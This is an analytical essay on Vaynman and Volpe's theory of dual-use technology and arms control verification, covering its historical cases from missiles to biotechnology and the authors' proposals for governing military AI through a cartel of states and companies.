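# Vaynman and Volpe's "Dual Use Deception": telling military from civilian technology, and what it means for arms control and AI

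## The argument: what inspectors must see and what states must hide

Arms control covers agreements in which states limit the weapons they may own or use. Almost every weapon they might want to limit relies on dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military applications. A rocket that launches weather satellites can also carry a warhead, and a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for a bomb. Every modern arms control agreement has limited something with a civilian use. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe ask why this overlap undermines some agreements but barely affects others. They attribute the difference to how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

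When *International Organization*, an international relations journal, published the article in its Summer 2023 issue, Vaynman was a political scientist at Temple University and Volpe taught defence analysis at the Naval Postgraduate School. The journal gave the article the 2023 Robert O. Keohane Award for the best research article by an untenured scholar.

Verification means using collected information to judge whether a state is keeping an agreement. A government can gather some of that information alone, with satellites, intercepted communications and spies. Scholars call this unilateral monitoring. Diplomats call the technical part of it, which includes satellites but not spies, national technical means. In cooperative monitoring, the other state agrees to admit inspectors, permit overflights or hand over records.

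### Why honest states turn inspectors away

Vaynman had already worked on the underlying problem with Andrew Coe, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put world military spending in 2016 at about $2.7 trillion. Two rivals who agreed to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons would both be richer, yet such agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, can't be the whole reason, because an honest state could open its territory to inspectors. Enough inspectors in enough places would detect cheating at once, so neither side would have to trust the other.

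Inspections reveal more than whether a state is complying. A team that visits a military base to confirm that it holds no banned missiles also learns how the base could be attacked. Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency–security trade-off and model it formally.

The model has two states. State B could build a new weapon, and state A wants to stop it. In each period B can pay a cost k to try, and the attempt succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, A learns of the attempt with probability τ, which goes up if B lets inspectors in. An agreement saves both sides the costs of arming and conflict. Call that saving S. A can pass up to the whole of S to B as a reward for good behaviour, and B will not cheat in secret as long as

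δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

W is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the new weapon, V is what B gets if A catches it and the agreement collapses, and δ, a number below one, discounts future gains. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, and the left-hand side is what B risks by cheating. B loses the reward if the weapon appears (λ), or if the attempt fails and A catches B (τ(1 − λ)).

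B therefore stays honest only if τ reaches some minimum, the floor. The floor is higher if B could build the weapon quickly or if the weapon would transform the balance of power, and lower when S is larger. If A's satellites and spies provide enough monitoring by themselves, the two states can sign what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. Otherwise B has to open up, and every increase in openness improves A's prospects in a war or an arms race against B. Past some point, the ceiling, A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. B anticipates this and refuses to open up that far. An agreement with inspectors is possible only if the floor is below the ceiling.

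Fear of cheating blocks arms control only when combined with fear of exposure. If inspectors learned nothing except whether B was cheating, there would be no ceiling, and some agreement would always be available, however strong B's temptation to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's most vivid evidence is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, and the Special Security Office, which had the job of concealing the weapons programmes, also guarded him. The United States was meanwhile backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Nearly every visit that Iraq blocked was to a site relevant to both weapons and Saddam's security. A government with weapons to hide would have blocked the same sites,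 and that is roughly how Washington interpreted the obstruction. But Iraq turned out to have no such weapons, and captured tapes record Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the next concession to inspectors would endanger the regime. Both facts favour the view that Iraq was protecting the regime. Coe and Vaynman also claim that without the trade-off the 2003 war would not have happened, a counterfactual that can't be settled from the tapes.

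Vaynman and Volpe also show that negotiators can soften the trade-off by designing inspections that reveal less. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspections on the same terms. It later proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

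In this earlier work, dual use is one of several aggravating factors. Another is the character of the state. Inspectors have fewer secrets to stumble on where the press is free and civilian firms own the relevant sites than where the army runs the factories. *Dual Use Deception* sets the character of the state aside and examines the technology much more closely.

### Telling a weapon from its civilian cousin

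Vaynman and Volpe draw on Robert Jervis's 1978 article *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a standard reference in the study of war, for the idea that cooperation depends on telling things apart. The security dilemma is that weapons one state buys for its own protection frighten its neighbours, who then arm themselves. Jervis argued that the dilemma nearly disappears when observers can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one, because peaceful states can then recognise each other and get warning of aggressive ones. He combined this with a second question, whether attack or defence has the advantage, to describe four possible worlds.

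Like Jervis, Vaynman and Volpe are concerned with what observers can tell apart, but they focus on telling military from civilian technology. Jervis wrote about weapons and had no particular account of what happens when the suspicious object is a civilian factory. Volpe had begun to address this in a 2019 article on 3D printing in nuclear programmes, where he asked whether machines that build parts from digital files would make it harder to distinguish a country that wants electricity from one that wants a bomb. In one of his scenarios, an inspector on a routine visit finds a file for printing a sphere of plutonium. The company explains that the file belongs to an experimental project, which leaves it unclear whether the country has broken its promise. Volpe did not settle whether 3D printing would make the distinction harder or easier overall, since the same digital records could also help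 outsiders follow a peaceful programme's activities. "Dual Use Deception" (2023) extends the question from nuclear programmes to weapons in general.

Vaynman and Volpe define distinguishability as how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. They break it into four attributes.

The first factor is physical characteristics. A warship differs from a merchant vessel in size, shape and building material, whereas some lethal biological agents with peaceful uses are microscopic. The second is development pathways, meaning whether the same equipment and techniques produce both the military and civilian versions or a producer would have to spend heavily to switch. The third is deployment patterns, since states may deploy similar objects in very different ways. In the 1970s the superpowers launched civilian space rockets from large above-ground centres and kept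 military missiles in underground silos at isolated ranges. The last is conversion speed, or how fast a state could turn the civilian version into a weapon. Slower conversion gives other states more time to notice it.

Each technology is scored as high or low, without a formula. In the coding guide in their online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask the researcher to weigh the four attributes by their importance for the technology in question and to note any that don't fit the overall pattern. This is a sensible way to treat technologies as different as torpedoes and computer viruses, but it makes borderline scores depend on the researcher's judgement.

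When the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, a satellite photograph of a factory reveals very little about whether it is breaking an arms control agreement, so a state can cheat in plain sight. To be as confident as it would be if the versions looked different, the other side must spend more on intelligence or send inspectors further into the factory. Vaynman and Volpe call this difficulty of gathering enough information to catch violations the detection constraint. Distinguishability determines only how much monitoring a state needs. They use another concept to explain how much that monitoring harms the state being inspected.

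### What an inspector learns by accident

Integration is how widely a technology is used within the armed forces and the civilian economy. The concept comes from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. Its two attributes are the range of uses and the marginal cost, or the cost of each further unit. Nuclear technology has a few important uses, for example, while ships have a great many. Marginal cost matters because cheaper technologies spread more widely, but that seems to make it a cause of integration rather than a part of it. In the appendix, Vaynman and Volpe also assess something rather different under the heading of integration, which is whether military equipment that relies on the technology is located near other military equipment.

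Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately because a technology can be widely used in one sector but not the other. Armies use artillery widely, but its main civilian use is avalanche control. Chemical weapons belong to specialised units with narrow missions, while the chemical industry is tied to most of the economy. Where the scores differ, Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments put protecting their forces ahead of economic power, so high military integration is a greater barrier to inspections than high civilian integration.

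Vaynman and Volpe's running example is an agreement to limit armed drones. A state could secretly build armed drones in civilian drone factories, so inspectors would want to visit those factories. But the visits could also reveal information the state wants to hide.

Drones share technology, so an inspector who examines one class of drone may learn the weak points of others that the agreement doesn't cover. The more kinds of drone a military uses, the more the inspector can learn. Armed forces also use drones in many missions and so keep them in many places, where an inspector who comes to see a drone can also see the equipment parked beside it. Both kinds of exposure harm a state's existing forces.

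The factory visit also exposes the country's capacity to produce weapons in future. An inspector who walks through a commercial drone plant learns how and where the country could make military drones in a war. An adversary could add that plant to a list of targets, or use the knowledge for sabotage in peacetime. The visitors might also engage in industrial espionage, for example by passing the design of an advanced power system to a competitor at home. The inspected country would then lose money and, if the adversary grew stronger as a result, some security.

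Inspectors at a nuclear plant, by contrast, learn a lot about the country's ability to make nuclear material and very little about its tanks, aircraft or other industries, because nuclear facilities tend to be isolated from everything else. Vaynman and Volpe describe this isolation as a natural firebreak.

High integration therefore makes it difficult for a state to prove compliance without revealing other military or commercial secrets, a problem Vaynman and Volpe call the disclosure constraint. It affects innocent states as much as guilty ones. A country that has never built an armed drone would still have reasons to keep foreign inspectors out of its drone factories.

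### Four zones

With two scores for each property there are four combinations, and Vaynman and Volpe attach a hypothesis to each.

| | High distinguishability | Low distinguishability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Permissive zone (H1). Best prospects: states need little extra monitoring and risk little by accepting it. | Detection constraint (H3). Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections, which they can tolerate over a narrow range of activities. |
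| **High integration** | Disclosure constraint (H4). Modest prospects: inspections are risky, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see. | Dead zone (H2). Worst prospects: states need close inspection and cannot accept the damage it would do. |

Vaynman and Volpe illustrate the permissive zone with long-range missiles since 1970, the detection constraint with nuclear technology, and the disclosure constraint with warships. They place cyber weapons in the dead zone and expect artificial intelligence to end up there too.

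H3 and H4 make the theory more than a ranking of easy and hard cases, because they predict different kinds of treaty as well as modest prospects for agreement. They predict that negotiators will write intrusive inspections into the treaty when a technology has few uses and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart, but will omit inspections or limit their time and place when the versions are easy to tell apart and the technology is used everywhere. A historian can check these predictions against the treaty texts without knowing how many agreements to expect.

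A toy calculation shows why the bottom right cell is so much worse than the cells next to it. The numbers are invented and do not come from Vaynman and Volpe. Suppose an agreement is possible when the amount of monitoring it needs, multiplied by the damage each unit of monitoring does, is less than the benefit of restraint. Let the benefit be 10. A distinguishable technology needs 2 units of monitoring and an indistinguishable one needs 8. Each unit does 1 unit of damage if the technology has few uses and 4 if it is used everywhere.

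- Permissive zone: 2 × 1 = 2
- Detection constraint: 8 × 1 = 8
- Disclosure constraint: 2 × 4 = 8
- Dead zone: 8 × 4 = 32

Only the dead zone exceeds 10, because the amount of inspection is multiplied by how harmful it is. A state can tolerate a lot of harmless inspection or a little harmful inspection, but not a lot of harmful inspection.

In this example, the outcome depends heavily on the benefit of restraint, which the two-by-two table leaves out. If restraint were worth 5, the two middle zones would fail as well. If it were worth 40, even the dead zone would produce an agreement. Reducing the damage would also make an agreement possible there. If a sensor like the one in the missile talks cut the damage per unit from 4 to 1, the total in the dead zone would fall to 8.

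Vaynman and Volpe allow for this weighing in principle. They expect the dead zone to contain few or no options whose security risks "do not outweigh" their benefits. But in H2 they make the stronger claim that the two constraints "doom arms control agreements." That holds only if the benefit of restraint never outweighs the damage, which the two properties don't guarantee. Coe and Vaynman's earlier model includes the benefit in the inequality as S, and a larger S reduces the amount of monitoring an agreement needs.

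### All else being equal

Vaynman and Volpe make an "all else being equal" argument about the separate effect of technology. They say this is not technological determinism, the view that machines settle what politics can do. They deliberately set aside the balance of power, domestic politics and enforcement, which other scholars have studied at length. They also hold monitoring tools constant in the theory, so better satellites do not count as making missiles more distinguishable.

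This seems a fair reply to the charge of determinism, but it leaves open whether the effect of technology is independent of other factors. In their conclusion, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that power and domestic politics may matter a great deal where technology poses few problems and hardly at all where it poses severe ones, and they leave the question to future research. In the appendix, they add that the size of the effect may vary with relative power and the number of states negotiating. If so, two equally powerful states might be able to agree on limits for a technology when twenty rivals could not.

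Causation may also run the other way. Deployment patterns count towards distinguishability, and governments choose how to deploy their weapons. A government that wants an agreement can keep its missiles where no one would mistake them for space rockets, while one that doesn't can mix the two. Some of the apparent effect of technology on cooperation may therefore come from whether governments already wanted to cooperate.

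Politics also affects decisions about how much verification is enough. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, discusses both papers in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He accepts that biotechnology is hard to distinguish and deeply embedded in legitimate industry, and that this helps explain why the treaty banning biological weapons still has no standing international verification system. But negotiations over such a system also failed because of ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls. According to Daley, the nature of the technology made those politics harder.

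Daley's other example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban would have needed inspections on the ground. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Neither number followed from the seismology, which was the same for both governments, because each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt to accept. The two governments disagreed about other things too, but they never closed this gap, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

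## The historical record: 24 technologies and four cases from the archives

Vaynman and Volpe tested their argument on every technology that states have used to arm themselves in the modern era. No agreed list of these technologies existed, so they made one, and they explain how in the appendix. They began with the defence analyst Andrew Krepinevich's list of military revolutions, compared it with economists' data sets and the US government's lists of critical technologies, and checked the result against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They also searched histories of failed negotiations for technologies that governments had tried to limit.

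"Dual Use Deception" covers 24 technologies. Five of them changed so much that they count as two episodes each, which makes 29 episodes. Rockets, for instance, count once for 1944–1970 and again for 1970–2020. A researcher who follows the codebook defines and scores each technology, traces its history and records every attempt to limit it. Vaynman and Volpe then judge how well the outcome matches the theory, based on whether governments reached an agreement, what monitoring it included, and whether negotiators ran into problems of detection or disclosure.

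The list includes only weapons and the platforms that carry them. It leaves out components such as fuel pumps, enabling technologies such as electricity, logistics such as railways, and means of production such as industrial machinery. Vaynman and Volpe argue that including these would have overstated the support for their theory. When they scored twelve excluded examples, ten fell in the dead zone, including two that matter for AI, semiconductors and high-performance computers. No government has seriously considered an arms control agreement on any of them. But states would gain little by limiting electricity, so the lack of a treaty on it is weak evidence that inspections are the obstacle.

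| Zone | Episodes | Support for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone (2) | Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology to 1970 | 2 strong |
| Dead zone (5) | Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; motor vehicles; space technology since 1970; biotechnology since 1953 | 4 strong, 1 moderate (biotechnology) |
| Detection constraint (6) | Nuclear technology; chemicals; biotechnology to 1953; rockets to 1970; firearms to 1840; hypersonic vehicles | 4 strong, 2 neutral (firearms, hypersonic vehicles) |
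| Disclosure constraint (16) | Ships; submarines; torpedoes; aeroplanes; helicopters; airships; air defence; armoured vehicles; artillery; railway guns; explosives; cruise missiles; drones to 2006; firearms since 1840; machine guns; lasers | 13 strong, 3 neutral (torpedoes, airships, railway guns) |

In total, Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one and neutral results in five. They find no episode that contradicts it.

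A simple count of agreements supports the theory's claim about distinguishability more clearly than its claim about integration. Governments negotiated limits in 15 of the 18 episodes with high distinguishability, and in the other three the winners of a war imposed limits on the losers. Governments reached agreements in only 4 of the 11 episodes with low distinguishability. Three of the six technologies under the detection constraint produced an agreement, compared with one of the five in the dead zone. That difference suggests integration matters, but it rests on very few cases. When weapons were easy to tell apart from civilian technology, governments limited widely used ones about as readily as niche ones. The case that integration matters therefore depends on how governments designed their treaties and what officials wrote in private.

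### Missiles and space rockets

In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson proposed to a disarmament conference in Geneva that the superpowers freeze their strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. But both countries used the same rockets for warheads and satellites, so a stockpile of space rockets could become a stockpile of missiles. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a modified R-7 missile, and in December 1962 US intelligence analysts reported that the Soviet space and missile programmes shared boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted both sides to declare the factories that made missiles or space rockets, announce every launch, let observers examine the vehicle beforehand and explain what each space rocket was for. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and the talks failed.

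By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles had become less alike. Space rockets had grown larger, still mostly used liquid fuel, and launched from well-known pads after days of preparation. Missiles tended to use solid fuel and sat in hardened silos or on mobile launchers, ready to fire at short notice. In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which produced limits on long-range missiles in 1972 and 1979, the United States stopped demanding inspections.

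Other scholars credit better satellites for this success. Vaynman and Volpe agree that satellites helped, and that nuclear parity and the memory of the Cuban missile crisis made limits more attractive. But US analysts had already located the main Soviet space facilities by 1962, and they still struggled to tell which rockets were weapons. When analysts reported in 1971 that they could separate the two programmes, they wrote about the new Soviet boosters and launch facilities.

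This answers only part of the objection. Observers can identify a missile by its silo only if they can see the silo, and Vaynman and Volpe note in the appendix that the differences became easier to observe as satellites improved. Both changes happened within a few years of each other, so we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

The failed freeze also fits the theory less well than its "strong" rating suggests. Long-range rockets had few uses, so the theory predicts that states would tolerate inspections of them, but neither superpower wanted inspections. The Soviet Union was behind and expected to catch up, which gave it a separate reason to reject a freeze. American officials worried that inspectors might learn the characteristics of US warheads. They privately concluded that inspections were not in the US interest, while their negotiators kept supporting them in public.

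### The failure to ban anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. In 1967 the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for inspections, partly because US officials thought they could tell a Soviet orbital bomb from a scientific satellite. During the 1970s spacecraft became much better at manoeuvring and docking, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The armed forces, which had used satellites mainly for nuclear missions, came to rely on them for conventional strikes and surveillance. By the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors depended on them too.

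Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. President Jimmy Carter's administration sought a verifiable ban, although senior officials had acknowledged in 1977 that verification would be extremely difficult. Soviet negotiators kept asking to add the Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown, to the list of banned weapons. Some Soviet analysts feared that the shuttle could drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow, though its cargo bay could not open during re-entry. The Americans insisted that they would never use the shuttle against satellites, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

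A report that the Reagan administration sent to Congress in 1984 is the best single document supporting the theory, because it contains both halves of the argument. The administration said that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because some spacecraft built for other missions could attack satellites. It added that inspections might help in principle, but the information they revealed could "create an unacceptable risk" to American military and civilian activities in space.

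The rival explanation is that relations between the superpowers collapsed. Détente, the relaxation of tension in the 1970s, ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the satellite talks had stalled before the invasion, and that the two governments signed the second SALT agreement, on missiles, in June 1979. This is a good comparison because the two negotiations dealt with different technologies under the same political conditions.

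The evidence from the 1980s is weaker. The United States successfully tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1985, and an administration that wanted the weapon had good reason to stress how hard a ban would be to verify. For the 1987–89 talks, Vaynman and Volpe rely on a White House memorandum from January 1985, two years before the talks began.

### Letting inspectors into nuclear plants

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them. It still lets them enrich uranium and separate plutonium if the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect the work. A US official wrote in 1967 that the treaty needed inspectors because the United States could often find a nuclear plant by itself but usually could not tell what was going on inside.

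West Germany was among the countries that would have to open their plants. Its officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the inspectors to steal nuclear technology. Vaynman and Volpe point out that these officials raised no similar fears about German tanks, bases or other industries. Inspections also benefited West Germany by letting the Soviet Union confirm that the West Germans were not building a bomb, which gave it less reason to attack.

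Some scholars see the treaty as superpower collusion, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to keep other countries from getting the bomb and coerced some of them into joining. Vaynman made a version of this argument with Coe in 2015. Other scholars emphasise the concessions that countries without nuclear weapons won in return for signing. Vaynman and Volpe accept that great powers had these incentives, but they think the bargain was possible only because inspections exposed so little outside the nuclear industry.

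The German evidence supports Vaynman and Volpe fairly well. It comes from a State Department memorandum on why the West Germans opposed the treaty, so any wider security fears they had should appear there. But the memorandum is an American account of German views. The case is also an easier test than the 1964 missile freeze, because the inspections covered peaceful nuclear programmes rather than existing arsenals.

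Later agreements follow the same pattern. The 2015 deal with Iran included some of the most intrusive inspections ever devised, but Iran refused to discuss limits on anything outside its nuclear programme.

Technology whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart may even help to enforce such agreements. In *Deniability in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2021), the political scientist Reid Pauly argues that a government caught working on a bomb is more likely to stop if it can claim that the work was always peaceful, because it then avoids audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers for backing down in public. Pauly acknowledges that inspectors who never learn what a country did in the past may find it harder to verify what it does next. Vaynman and Volpe leave enforcement out of their theory, so they count low distinguishability only as an obstacle.

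### Counting battleships from outside

At Washington in 1922 and London in 1930, the great naval powers limited the total tonnage of their battleships and aircraft carriers, along with the size and design of smaller warships, but did not agree to inspections. Ships had so many military and commercial uses that foreign inspectors in a shipyard could have learned a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the powers didn't need inspectors, because heavy guns, armour and powerful engines set a warship apart from a merchant ship. Shipyards also built warships individually, often in the open and over long periods, so intelligence services could follow the work from outside.

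Some scholars think states limit weapons like these because the weapons are expensive and useful for attack. Vaynman and Volpe respond that this doesn't explain the form of the agreements, in which states relied on their own intelligence or restricted what inspectors could see.

This is the weakest of the four cases. Vaynman and Volpe quote no negotiator who rejected inspections for fear of exposing other ships. Telling warships from merchant ships was only part of the problem. States could easily recognize a battleship, but to verify the Washington treaty they had to know whether it was heavier than its owner claimed. The treaty restrained battleship building for a while, but it set off a race to build heavy cruisers up to the permitted limit.

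### Same scores, different zones

Chemical technology and post-1953 biotechnology have the same scores: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. But chemical technology is classified under the detection constraint, and biotechnology in the dead zone.

Vaynman and Volpe explain in the appendix that, with mixed scores like these, the zone depends on whether military or commercial concerns mattered more in each case. By the 1990s the chemical industry was mature, had few secrets that would help a competitor, and was used to government inspectors. It helped write procedures that protected confidential information. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention gave inspectors access to any site but let the host lock away data and cover sensitive equipment. Biotechnology companies were still making discoveries they wanted to protect, and they opposed inspections. An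 attempt to add a verification system to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention failed in 2002.

A fast-moving industry plausibly has more to fear from inspectors than a mature one, but the codebook has no score for this, so researchers have to decide which zone a technology belongs in by studying the same negotiations that the zone is meant to explain. Vaynman and Volpe's general rule, that governments put their armed forces before their industries, would place both technologies under the detection constraint. The 1972 convention would then count against the theory, because it is a broad ban with no inspections, and the theory predicts narrow agreements with intrusive inspections under that constraint.

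The dates are also a problem. Vaynman and Volpe start the period of high civilian integration in 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA. But by their own account civilian uses took off in 1973, when researchers learned to modify living organisms genetically, and US regulators did not approve a genetically engineered diabetes drug until 1982. Both came after the convention. Commercial secrecy therefore explains the failure in 2002 much better than it explains the lack of inspections in 1972.

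Vaynman and Volpe give other reasons for the 1972 outcome. The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme because it saw little military use for such weapons, and it assumed that the Soviet Union would have little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union did cheat, investing heavily in biological weapons.

### What counts as support

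Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory, wrote the codebook and judged the results themselves. Some of their scores look generous, but they published their case studies in full, so other researchers can dispute each score.

Under the detection constraint, for example, three very different outcomes all count as strong support: the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with its intrusive inspections; the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons but had no verification; and the failed missile freeze. Vaynman and Volpe can explain each of them, but a prediction that fits all three is hard to refute.

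More than half of the strong ratings are for the disclosure constraint. For explosives, modern firearms, lasers, machine guns and ships, the appendix gives the same reason, that "states used unilateral means to monitor compliance." But states can have other reasons to leave out inspections. Several of the laser agreements forbid one country's forces to endanger another's crews with lasers, and a dazzled crew can report the violation without an inspector. The entry for ships includes a voluntary United Nations arms register. Neither example shows that governments feared what inspectors might see.

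The ratings also treat the absence of an agreement inconsistently. No government has tried to negotiate limits on hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, and Vaynman and Volpe rate that outcome as neutral. There has never been an agreement on ordinary motor vehicles either, though armies and rebels often mount machine guns on pickup trucks, and they count this as strong support for their theory. The difference is logical because the theory predicts failure for trucks and only modest prospects for hypersonic vehicles, so the lack of an agreement confirms the first prediction but is weak evidence about the second. But they record no attempt to limit trucks, so inspection problems can't have caused negotiations to fail.

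Vaynman and Volpe use this reasoning themselves to exclude bayonets from the data. They say states had little incentive to control bayonets, and that including them would bias the results towards the theory. The same seems true of pickup trucks. Without the trucks, the dead zone contains three clear failures (cyber weapons, recent drones and anti-satellite weapons) and one flawed treaty.

### Distinguishability as a choice

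The rocket case is evidence against the objection that governments make their weapons easier to recognise because they already want an agreement. The superpowers put missiles in silos and on mobile launchers so that the missiles would survive an attack. This also made them easier to tell from space rockets, which helped the SALT negotiators, but that seems to have been a side effect.

Other cases show more clearly that governments can choose how easy it is to tell military from civilian technology. West Germany kept its nuclear programme open to reassure Moscow. The United States gave the Moon landings to NASA, a civilian agency. NASA worked mostly in public, which made the programme easier to distinguish from military projects. Governments have also deliberately made the distinction harder. In both world wars, navies disguised armed ships as merchant vessels to lure submarines to the surface.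 More recently, China has used civilian ships for what appear to be military purposes, and Iran has launched a satellite from the kind of mobile vehicle that normally carries missiles.

The objection is therefore stronger for scores that depend on deployment than for scores that depend on the physical object. No government can, for example, make a microbe in a weapons laboratory look different from the same microbe in a vaccine laboratory.

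## From weapons to AI: the authors' forecast and their proposed cartel

In the conclusion of "Dual Use Deception", Vaynman and Volpe predict that artificial intelligence will end up in their theory's dead zone. They expect military AI systems to look like civilian ones, because any sign of a system's purpose will lie deep in its code. A rival would need access to the system's inner workings to tell the two apart. They also expect AI to spread through the armed forces and the economy, improving many other products and weapons. A government that let foreigners examine one system could therefore expose others that use the same algorithms, so it would refuse, and nobody could verify an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe think these obstacles would remain even if governments understood AI's effects and agreed that limits were in their interest.

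Later evidence fits both scores. AI-powered weapons run on models that developers first built for civilians, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025). An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the United States, China, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates as racing to integrate AI widely into their armed forces. Only the theory so far supports the last step of the forecast, that high integration will lead states to refuse inspections.

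### Rules for behaviour

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that if governments can't verify limits on a capability, they could agree on rules for behaviour and watch for the effects of breaking them. A rule against disabling hospital computer networks, for example, wouldn't require anyone to inspect another country's software. The laser agreements in the data set already work roughly like this.

The drawback is that a government can respond only after the harm is done. Vaynman and Volpe think this may be tolerable, but that depends on the harm. For example, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons, and the first visible violation of that commitment could be a nuclear launch.

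Rules for behaviour also require someone to work out who caused the harm. If the rule is specifically about AI, they must also show that AI was involved, which is hard because a missile aimed by software leaves the same crater as one aimed by a person. Behavioural rules therefore seem most useful when they forbid an effect regardless of its cause.

### Extrapolating from weapons

Vaynman and Volpe describe AI as an enabling technology, a category their data set excludes, so none of the 29 episodes tests the forecast directly. The scores for semiconductors and high-performance computers don't substitute for a direct test. They warn that counting such cases would overstate the effect of technology, because rivals may both gain by competing over these technologies.

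AI could be different in exactly this respect. If some uses of AI threaten a catastrophe, the benefit of restraint could be very large.

The appendix also describes a case closer to a historical test, the Treaty of Versailles, which restricted German arms manufacturing after the First World War. Allied inspectors had to distinguish general-use machinery from machinery built specially for war, such as lathes for making guns. They had about 7,000 factories to check, and many of the machines could do both jobs. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery under the guise of railway work. The Allies left much of the machinery in place, so inspectors had to keep coming back, often without warning. The case supports the forecast about detection for a general-purpose technology, a kind the data set leaves out. It is less informative about disclosure, because Germany had lost the war and couldn't refuse.

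Vaynman and Volpe's treatment of computing suggests another approach to AI. Their data set excludes information technology as a whole but includes cyber weapons, which use computing to break into or disrupt other systems. By the same rule, AI would enter the data set as part of particular weapons, each with its own scores. An AI-guided torpedo and an AI tool for planning battles might well fall into different zones.

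### The cartel

Vaynman and Volpe took roughly this approach in "Competition and Collusion", their chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the collection's papers. The chapter covers existing AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Vaynman and Volpe define as highly autonomous AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work.

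Vaynman and Volpe still expect attempts to control AI itself to fail. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because its inspectors would learn much more about a country's other secrets than nuclear inspectors do. Instead they ask how AI will affect weapons that observers can currently recognise. Some earlier enabling technologies, such as the internal combustion engine, made military equipment easier to tell from civilian equipment, while digital computing made it harder.

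Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make military technology harder to distinguish from civilian technology. Retraining a model could convert a civilian system to military use in hours rather than months. AI also removes the need for crew compartments and other visible features built for people on board. An uncrewed cargo ship fitted with missile launchers might look just like a commercial one.

But Vaynman and Volpe think governments can resist this trend. In 2023 they mostly treated distinguishability as a given and asked what followed from it, but by 2025 they had made it a goal of policy. Their main precedent is the separation of missiles from space rockets, which was a side effect of other decisions. A cartel would have to create the distinction deliberately and by agreement.

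The cartel's members would be the leading AI states and companies. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that the United States could impose standards alone, since its restrictions on chip exports didn't stop the Chinese company DeepSeek from building competitive models. They also think a deal between Washington and Beijing would leave out too many other governments and firms. They say cartels work best when the members are few and have similar interests and capabilities.

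Members would then agree on markers for military systems. Vaynman and Volpe offer preliminary examples and leave the detailed rules to a later study:

- **Watermarks.** Every military system would carry a cryptographic identifier, which would be optional for civilian systems.
- **Distinct hardware.** Military AI might run on dedicated chips, and developers might build it on computers with no connection to civilian networks.
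- **Safety protocols.** Military systems would have to reach decisions in ways that people could follow and audit, while civilian systems could remain opaque.

Regular audits would check that the markers were present and working. Finally, members would share military AI or offer security guarantees only to countries that complied, which would extend the standards to their allies. The model for this step is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports. The group barred India from sensitive technology until 2008, when India won a contested exemption.

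*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) rejects the idea of restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI, arguing that they are the same technology deployed in different contexts. Vaynman and Volpe could accept that description, because their markers mostly concern how armed forces build and deploy AI.

### Why companies might join

Most leading AI developers are private companies, so the cartel would need their cooperation. Vaynman and Volpe expect them to join for three commercial reasons, and cite a precedent for each. Some buyers pay more for certified products, as they do for wood approved by the Forest Stewardship Council. Firms also fear exclusion. The American chemical industry stood to lose as much as $600 million a year if it stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also make compliance cheaper. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, 86 countries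 supply customs checks that no company could provide alone.

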